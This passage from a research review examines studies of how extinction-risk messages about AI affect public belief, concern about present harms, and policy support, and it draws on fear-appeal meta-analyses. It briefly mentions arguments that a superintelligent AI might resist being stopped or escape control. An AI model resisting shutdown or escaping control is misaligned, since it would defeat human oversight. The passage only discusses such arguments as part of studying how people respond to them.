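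The first, much smaller poll had the opposite result. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. Each argument in that poll had a list of counterarguments below it. When Grace and Young removed the lists in later rounds, estimates rose overall. They did not randomly assign people to see the lists, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. The lists are still the most likely explanation, and a split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance.

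Few people hear the case for extinction risk without also hearing someone dismiss it, so a test that presents only one side probably overstates the effect the same text would have in a newspaper or on social media. However, the counterarguments had an advantage because they came last and nobody answered them. One reader of the survey suggested adding a reply to each, which might cancel or reverse the fall in belief.

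The answer format also changed the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice without remembering it. People with buttons gave lower estimates from the start. Young thinks this is because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

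The most useful part of AI Impacts' design was a dummy argument, used as a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Its content should not have made anyone more afraid of extinction, so any change after reading it would come from the test itself, including that introduction.

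The music argument, which had no bearing on extinction, ranked third from last at raising estimates of extinction risk, so at least two real arguments did worse. Yet readers rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they thought it was a good argument about music. The compellingness ratings therefore look close to useless for predicting who will change their mind. With only about 45 readers per argument, though, the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

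The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, performed worst. It told readers that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Participants' initial estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so the experts' figure was reassuring to many of them. The arguments that raised estimates most described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims or dangerous tools. Arguments about AI as a rival species raised them somewhat less.

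### A talk at Harvard and a public debate

The Harvard test by Kestin and Soares is easy to misreport because the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% while the average rose by only about six points. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the researchers treated 40–60% as 50% and 60–80% as 70%. The median, which is the middle participant's estimate, could therefore move only in jumps, and it rose 20 points once enough people crossed 60%. Of the 89 participants, 61% chose the same range both times, 33% moved up and 7% moved down.

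The people who changed their beliefs were mostly those who knew least about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of it.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

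The result for experts is based on two people. The pattern among the others is stronger, and it makes sense because someone who has read the arguments before has less to learn from hearing them again. But participants rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

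The audience was self-selected, which affects how far the result applies. People who attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, and their average estimate was 50.5% before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. People answering the Harvard question were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have pushed estimates up.

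Self-selection alone cannot explain the rise, because the same 89 people answered twice. It may have made the rise larger than it would be in an ordinary audience, if people who chose to attend were unusually open to the argument, or smaller, if they had already accepted most of it. The large shift among newcomers hints that an ordinary audience would move more, but there were only fifteen newcomers, and they had also chosen to attend.

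After a 13-minute talk, Kestin questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues. One was that language models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier systems would have. Estimates of extinction risk still rose, whereas they fell when AI Impacts printed counterarguments. One difference is that Soares could reply to each objection.

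The case for extinction risk may not gain support when opponents have equal time. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell before a Canadian audience, arguing that AI poses an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the opening vote as 67% for the motion and 33% against. According to Munk Debates (2023), which staged the event, only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, and the headline on its page indicates that the shift was towards the sceptics. A yes-or-no vote would miss anyone who became more or less worried without changing sides, so it is less sensitive than the Harvard questions. The result still does not support the idea that hearing the arguments at length reliably makes people more afraid.

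### Asking readers whether they changed their minds

The most impressive percentages come from *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study in which Noah Wilson looked for effective ways to recruit the public to AI safety. It reports that 79% of 100 participants became more concerned about catastrophic risks after a survey that took about three minutes. The participants were 80 Americans from Prolific and 20 of Wilson's friends and family. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of how AI might pursue goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old hires an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story in which humans gradually lose control to AI.

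Wilson asked people once, after reading, whether the text had affected their concern, rather than measuring their concern before and after. The options were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned". This format encourages people to say yes, because it signals that the study is about change and offers three ways to report an increase but only one to report a decrease. It also relies on people knowing how they would have answered a few minutes earlier. Only 19% reported no change, whereas 65% of participants in the AI Impacts poll gave exactly the same estimate before and after reading a comparable text. The arguments differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the way Wilson asked the question.

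The story produced the largest average increase in concern, 1.88 on Wilson's scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for the explanation of literal goals. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. He also reports an effect size, Cohen's *f*, of 0.228, which he mistakenly describes as a moderate impact on concern. Cohen's *f* here measures how far apart the four groups were, and it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same average amount, however large. Wilson had no group that read nothing, so his study cannot show how much reading a text raised concern.

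An October 2025 experiment for the website Clearer Thinking was better designed to measure change, and it found very little. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 to 4. They were randomly assigned to see either a one-sentence definition of each problem or the definition plus a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the longer text explained why such a system might resist being stopped and warned that it could end all life on earth.

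Across the 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. This result does not quite justify Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to 0.3. A rise of 0.3 would be worthwhile for a campaign that takes each reader a few minutes.

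Both groups in the experiment also read a definition of every danger, so it tested the effect of extra information, which is a narrower question than whether an extinction message works. The 0.14 effect covers deepfakes, scams and job losses as well as superintelligence, and the effect on any one of them could be larger. People were already worried, with a median score of 2.63 out of 4. The result mainly counts against the view that explaining the dangers in more detail would make the public much more alarmed.

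### Why the shifts differ so much

Longer exposure may explain why the Harvard audience, which listened for an hour, shifted more than the participants in the AI Impacts poll, who read a short argument and barely changed their views. In the Observatory's tests, longer articles tended to raise awareness more, with clear exceptions. But the Harvard rise was about the same as the one the Observatory found from single articles and videos, so an hour of listening did not produce a larger shift than those did.

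Far longer exposure has barely changed the views of people who had already thought the issue through. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

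Misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics typically distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more. Many participants who changed their estimates did not credit the debate. Three of the six concerned people who became less worried said it was because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report a similar outcome from an earlier and larger tournament, in which four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either specialists or superforecasters.

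The audience therefore seems to matter more than the number of hours. A typical member of the public who says "15%" has probably never needed a number before and can easily revise it, whereas a forecaster who says "0.1%" after weeks of work has reasons for it. This also explains why the same talk at Harvard moved newcomers by 12 points but hardly moved the people most familiar with the topic. Large shifts among the public may partly reflect how loosely people held their first answer, in which case the second may not last either. The Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist, but neither it nor any of the other studies of the public described here measured whether the effect lasted.

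The remaining explanation is that the studies used different methods. The Observatory, Harvard and Wilson studies all found substantial shifts, but none had a control group. The two studies that made some kind of comparison found small shifts. This contrast exaggerates the effect of lacking a control group, because the Clearer Thinking study compared its text with a shorter one, and the AI Impacts poll used a dummy that readers may have taken for a real warning. Still, an average rise of six or seven points is best treated as an upper estimate of how much a typical article or talk changes people's beliefs in the first hour.

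### Which studies measured support for policy

Most of these studies measured only belief or concern. The AI Impacts poll and the Clearer Thinking experiment did not test effects on support for regulation, and the Harvard survey measured only whether respondents thought AI risk should be a global priority. The main exceptions are the Observatory's second round and Wilson's pilot.

In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, participants answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to two questions based on the demands of the 2023 pause letter.

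| Question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | "Yes" or "maybe" before | "Yes" or "maybe" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should laboratories pause training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months? | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Should the US government impose a pause if they do not? | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

These rises are large, and the low starting point left room for them. Elsey and Moss found 51% support for a pause in the same month, but their survey did not offer "maybe" as an answer. Among people who wanted laboratories to pause, the share who also wanted the government to enforce a pause rose from 70% to 80%. After the CNN video and Yudkowsky's article, participants also rated themselves 1.5 points more likely, on a ten-point scale, to vote in a referendum on a pause. This question did not measure which way they would vote.

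Several of the items argued for a pause. The CNN video explained "why A.I. experiments must be paused", and the CNBC video made the case for stopping for six months. The groups that watched these videos afterwards showed the highest support for a pause by laboratories, at 54% each. Viewers may have wanted a pause because they became more afraid of extinction, or they may simply have accepted a professor's recommendation. Telling these explanations apart would require two versions of the same video, one with the recommendation and one without.

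Wilson's pilot has the same weakness. Of his participants, 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, and the story about losing control had the highest average. That story gave readers a case for regulation along with a case for worrying. In it, one character proposes regulating all AI companies so that they move slowly and safely, and argues with another who objects that foreign competitors would catch up.

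Randomised experiments on other messages about AI show that framing can change support for policy. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes a test in a nationally representative survey in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. The questions covered developing, funding and banning AI. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans and found that a negative message about AI's environmental effects raised support for regulation. A message does not need to mention extinction to have that effect. Whether extinction adds anything is a question for experiments that randomise the extinction content itself, such as the headline tests by Hoes and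 Gilardi and Roniger's comparison of articles in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*

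## Experiments on whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a critical reply, the editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues. They added that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the arguments for regulating them.

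In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender accused company laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also criticised as toothless the voluntary commitments that AI executives made after meeting President Biden in the summer of 2023. They wanted regulators to look at harms that were already happening, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

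These critics combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a person who hears that AI could cause extinction will worry less about bias, misinformation or job loss. The second is that governments, news organisations and funders give present harms less time and money than they would if nobody talked about extinction. Either could be true without the other. For example, a minister might devote a summit to loss of control while voters remain as worried about their jobs as before. Survey experiments can test the first claim but provide almost no evidence about the second.

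Neither kind of evidence can show whether a shift of attention would be a mistake. Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If he is right and the risk of extinction is more than tiny, some attention should shift to it. Critics who think the risk is imaginary would regard any shift as a loss. Price wants one community to work on both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about AI today can limit what is possible later.

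### Three experiments in 2024

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction talk distracts individuals from present harms by comparing people who read headlines about AI's existential risk, present harms or benefits with a control group that read none. The questions and samples differed across their three studies, and nobody could take part twice.

| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants | Ratings | Statements rated per category |
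|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability | One, chosen at random |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact | One, chosen at random |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact | All, in random order |

In Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi split the ambiguous capability question into two, asking how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Someone might think AI is capable of replacing most translators, doubt that it will do so within ten years, and expect the effect on society to be modest if it did. After the first two studies, the researchers were unsure how differently participants treated the questions, so they asked all three in Study 3, which also repeated the earlier tests.

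The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted P-value corrects for the number of tests, and P-values below 0.005 appear as 0.00.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
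| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Readers of the headlines came to see AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that they would fall. Of these increases, only the one in Study 1 remained significant after correction, and it was about two-thirds as large as the increase for existential risks.

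The Study 1 result does not prove that extinction messages make people care more about present harms. A headline about AI destroying humanity implies that AI is powerful, and a powerful technology can presumably also take jobs or spread misinformation. Readers could therefore have raised their estimate of what AI can do without becoming more worried about it.

### The fall in Study 2

The one negative estimate, the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, is for impact, where distraction seems most likely to appear. Someone who has just read five items about the end of humanity may still think biased hiring software is as common as before, but see its impact as smaller by comparison.

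The rise of 0.11 points in Study 3 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.40, calculated from the published figures. A P-value of 0.45 corresponds to an estimate about 0.755 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.11 / 0.755, or about 0.146. The interval therefore extends 1.96 × 0.146, or about 0.29 points, in each direction.

Study 3 is thus evidence against any fall larger than about 0.18 points, or 2% of the scale's range. A fall of that size would be a little over half as large as the rise that the same headlines produced in existential capability ratings on the ten-point scale. A fall of 0.1 points remains possible, as does a moderate rise. With the 90% interval that Rainey recommends for arguing that an effect is negligible, the largest plausible fall is 0.13 points.

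This interval is wide for a study of 4,800 people. If all of them had rated impact, in four groups of 1,200, a standard error of 0.146 would mean that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. That is implausibly large for an average of several ratings between 1 and 10. The most likely explanation is that Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants among the different measures, so that each estimate comes from far fewer people than the total suggests.

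Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the studies either. The raw P-value in Study 2 was below 0.005, so the standard error of the 0.42-point fall was at most about 0.15. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, which is at least 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap that large would occur in only about one in a hundred pairs of studies. This calculation somewhat overstates the conflict because it uses the most discrepant result, selected after the results were known.

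Differences between the studies' samples and questions may have affected the results. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one present harm, whereas those in Study 3 rated every harm on the list, which may have reminded them how serious some of the others were. Separate estimates for British and American participants would help to test whether nationality mattered.

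Another approach is to pool the studies, weighting each estimate by its precision. If the standard error in Study 2 is taken as 0.15, the average change is about −0.15 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.05. The pooled evidence rules out a large loss of concern about the impact of present harms, but a small one remains quite possible. The article's title makes the stronger claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract", while in the text Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

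### How far the result applies

Critics of extinction talk mostly have in mind months or years of news coverage, whereas participants in this experiment read only five headlines once. Repetition might distract people too gradually for this experiment to detect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting. The headlines still changed participants' views of existential risk. If each increase in that concern reduced concern about present harms, some of the reduction should have appeared in the same answers, but it mostly did not.

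Timing is a harder problem, because the first study took place eight months after the CAIS statement and many participants had presumably already encountered its message. If the 2023 coverage had distracted the public from present harms, it would have distracted the control group too, so comparing the groups in 2024 would not reveal that. The experiments measure the effect of a few more headlines on a public already familiar with the warning.

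Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing, while an extinction story in a newspaper usually replaces some other story. An editor with room for one article on AI may have to choose between superintelligence and facial recognition. A test of that choice would compare people who read the existential headlines with people who read the headlines about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the coefficients in their article appear to compare each with the control group.

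Rating each danger separately also avoids the trade-off central to the hypothesis. A participant can rate both extinction and job loss a 9, but cannot rank both first or spend the same evening campaigning on each. Tests that require participants to choose between themes are therefore stricter.

Hoes and Gilardi did collect some answers of this kind. Their 19 outcomes include rankings of AI's effects by impact and, from Study 2, by likelihood. They also asked about the importance of other societal issues, support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign it, and, in Study 2, support for AI governance and policies. The article doesn't report results for any of these, so it cannot show whether existential headlines changed people's willingness to support regulation or sign a petition. The data and code are in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others can run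 those analyses.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that respondents are "much more concerned" with present harms than with existential risks. Participants rated present harms higher on AI's capability to cause them and on likelihood, but rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. None of these three ratings measures worry, because a person can think a house fire much less likely than a parking fine and still worry more about the fire.

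The researchers have a reasonable reply. They preregistered the hypothesis, tested it on large samples and repeated the test after improving the questions. A factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together, showed that people treat existential and present risks as separate subjects, so concern about one need not reduce concern about the other. People who had just read about catastrophe also still rated present harms above existential risks, both in likelihood and in AI's capability to cause them.

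In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says the finding shows that debate about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The experiments are good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't more or less automatically push other dangers out of people's minds, but they are much weaker evidence about slow changes in what the public talks about.

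### Summits, laws and news coverage

Researchers mostly at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made a detailed version of the institutional claim. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. They argue there is a "visibility gap" between this evidence and the agendas of the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, which both prioritized speculative catastrophes.

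The summit's programme supports them, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. But the organisers had said beforehand that bias, misinformation and automation were better handled by existing international processes and national governments. The narrow agenda is a sign of neglect only if those other bodies fail to address these harms. The literature review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues shows that researchers have documented many present harms, but it does not measure how much attention governments gave them elsewhere.

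Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, goes further, describing the shift as a tactic. He notes that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the CAIS statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU law then under negotiation.

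This sequence is as consistent with ordinary lobbying as with a successful distraction. Companies had a financial reason to weaken the AI Act whether or not anyone mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril also attributes the two warnings of 2023 to AI executives, but few people at the leading laboratories signed the pause letter, and the CAIS statement came from a nonprofit and was supported by hundreds of academics. He offers no direct evidence of the executives' motives.

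American lawmaking has not followed the pattern the institutional claim predicts. Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the CAIS statement, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate existential risk, makes the opposite complaint to Hanna and Bender's. As of September 2024, the state laws it surveys mostly covered privacy, deepfakes, transparency and discrimination, and none outside California addressed an existential threat. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, after signing several on deepfakes.

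Laws on catastrophic risk came later. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in the last four months of 2025, require large developers to publish plans for managing such risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Regulating AI* (2026) examines reports by AI committees in 18 states, which list risks including worker displacement, bias in hiring and mishandling of sensitive data. Legislators plainly did not stop addressing present harms, but this doesn't prove that they would have done no more about them if the extinction warnings had never appeared.

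News coverage also mentions societal risks more often than existential ones. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common of the six categories, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also reports that journalists focus more than academic researchers do on tangible effects on society, such as misinformation and misuse.

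Those counts suggest that extinction did not dominate the news as a whole. They are less useful for showing whether it displaced other topics, because Allaham and colleagues rank the categories over nearly three years, including more than a year before the warnings. Heavy coverage of extinction in a single month would barely change the total. The researchers also could not retrieve the text of about three-quarters of the articles they selected, often because of paywalls, so the newspapers that policymakers read may be underrepresented.

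### Does attention to one risk take it from another?

All the evidence on institutions runs into the same obstacle, which is that nobody can observe 2023 without the extinction warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to make progress by writing out the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

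- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so for each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

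Their discussion of investment is one example. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth, and probably for much of the concern about extinction too. Extra money could in any case pay for work on both present and future problems. They make a similar point about executives, who have long influenced policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, and have usually played down the risks there. On legislation, they cite Newsom's choices and Biden's order.

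Some of the paper's other examples are weaker. To show that companies do not steer debate towards the future, the paper mentions that Google's chief executive called biased outputs from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company can react quickly to an embarrassing product and still prefer that legislators discuss superintelligence. Showing that the critics have not proved causation does not refute them either, since a distraction could exist without anyone having documented it. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's lead authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not neutral in the dispute.

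Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing toxic and biased material from a training dataset may reduce discrimination while doing little to prevent an AI system from escaping control. A developer or regulator with a fixed budget would have to divide it between these two goals. Other measures could serve both. Independent audits, for instance, might uncover both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

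They rely largely on a late 2023 review by an AI governance researcher for evidence that present harms have not lost attention. The review covered policy, web searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. Several prominent critics of AI companies gained followers faster during the burst of publicity about extinction than before it. Grants also held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research, $1.10 million over two years, compared with $1.00 million over three years in 2021.

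The same reviewer used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects, controlling for general interest in AI. An increase of one standard deviation in existential risk searches was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for "copyright" and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. The estimate for "AI ethics" was slightly negative, and the one for "algorithmic bias" was slightly positive, with an interval that included zero. The model assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful in a year with so much AI news. The reviewer described the evidence as weak.

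Grant totals show that funding for work on present harms grew, which rules out a sudden collapse. But interest in AI was growing everywhere in 2023, so this funding might have grown more without the extinction warnings. The grants also came only months after the warnings, and foundations often take longer than that to change their priorities.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, publicly said he was wrong more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared. He gave up both the claim about individual opinion and the claim about policy. In his view, people focused on AI safety and people focused on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though the two camps are generally unwilling to work together. This is an informed observer's judgement about coalitions in Washington, and no experiment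 has tested it.

Other researchers still consider it unsettled whether extinction talk distracts institutions. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared manifesto-style texts by people who stress existential risk, people who want to accelerate AI and scholars who stress present harms. They argue that competing narratives like these can narrow the range of policies that governments consider, so the danger is not limited to extinction talk. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (September 2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compared the visibility gap described by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues with the results of the Zurich experiments. They concluded that the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction talk simply distracts individuals, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators'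 attention.

Researchers could test the claim of distraction more directly by counting the hours that legislative committees spent on each kind of risk, or the staff that regulators assigned to it, and comparing bodies that took up the extinction warnings with similar ones that did not. The warnings would not be randomly assigned, and the bodies that took them up probably already differed from the others. But the comparison would measure the time and money that critics say have been diverted from present harms, which a participant's rating of job loss on a ten-point scale cannot do.

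## An experiment comparing fearful and hopeful articles

The second dispute over extinction messages is whether they frighten people into giving up. Johanna Roniger tested a version of this idea for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford by giving some Americans a frightening article about AI and others a more hopeful one. Decades of research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by stressing a threat, give some idea of what to expect.

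### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. The model draws on several earlier theories, including Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the rest of the message. If it seems serious and relevant, they become afraid, which motivates them to look for a way to escape. They then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

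People who are confident on both points try to control the danger. They think about how to reduce it and usually do what the message recommends. People who doubt either point try to control their fear instead. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) describes three ways of doing this: denying the risk, refusing to think about it, and dismissing the message as manipulation.

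An extinction message describes a threat that is about as severe as possible and includes every reader. For a message about AI, response efficacy might mean believing that regulation would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy might mean believing that one could help bring about regulation. If the message covers neither, readers rely on what they already believe. The model therefore predicts that someone who thinks governments cannot control technology companies will respond to such a message with denial or avoidance.

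Most research on the model concerns health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by getting a tetanus vaccine. Regulating AI, by contrast, requires collective action. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) applied the model to environmental risks too, many of which also need a collective response.

The model's most distinctive claim is that threat and efficacy multiply each other's effects. If they do, making a message more frightening achieves nothing when readers see no effective response, whereas if the effects add up, a more frightening message is more persuasive whatever readers think of the response. Researchers have tried to settle this with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

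### What the meta-analyses found

Allen and Witte's French article is a shortened version of *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), for which they pooled data from more than 100 articles. Stronger fear appeals were slightly more persuasive than weaker ones. The strength of the appeal correlated with attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15), which corresponds to standardised effects of about 0.2 to 0.3. Defensive reactions such as denial also increased with fear (a correlation of 0.20). They were more common when the message conveyed less efficacy, and people who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the recommendation.

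These results fit the idea that fear can produce two competing reactions, but they do not show that threat and efficacy multiply each other's effects. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between the two. Among messages that conveyed little efficacy, frightening ones unexpectedly persuaded people more than mild ones. Allen and Witte suggest there may have been too few studies to detect an interaction. Their advice to health campaigns, that strong fear appeals work only alongside equally strong efficacy messages, goes further than their data support.

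In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. The effect was 0.43 when the message included an assurance that the recommended action would work or that people could carry it out, and 0.21 when it included neither. The results supported the hypothesis that fear appeals without such assurance are less effective, and contradicted the stronger hypothesis that they backfire.

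The idea that frightening messages can backfire remains common in practical advice. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, this can happen when health messages frighten people without explaining how to reduce the risk. Such messages may backfire in particular cases, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which they did so on average. They also found that the most frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

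*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reported a result closer to Witte's model. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and six qualified. More threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and more efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (0.71).

This design is a better test of whether the two factors multiply, but there are only six such studies. Individual experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled also disagree, so the model evidently describes some situations better than others. Wong and Cappella found that a frightening message had almost no effect on intentions when it conveyed low efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect when it conveyed high efficacy (0.81). Ordoñana and colleagues, who studied tetanus vaccination, found similar effects with an efficacy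 message (0.52) and without one (0.59).

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect with more efficacy information | Effect with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| *Threatening communication* | 6 studies | 0.31 | No significant effect |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The last row comes from *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), which examined the two kinds of efficacy separately. The row compares messages that stated the response works with messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the response made no significant difference. By contrast, *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014) describes self-efficacy as the more important of the two. Bigsby and Albarracín's result is not conclusive, because they mostly compared results across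 experiments. They found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy independently and measured intentions or behaviour.

Their meta-analysis is also not fully independent of the 2015 one, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one reuses more than half of the earlier sample. But according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), even researchers who disagree about fear agree that it helps to tell people how to deal with a threat.

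### How well these results apply to extinction

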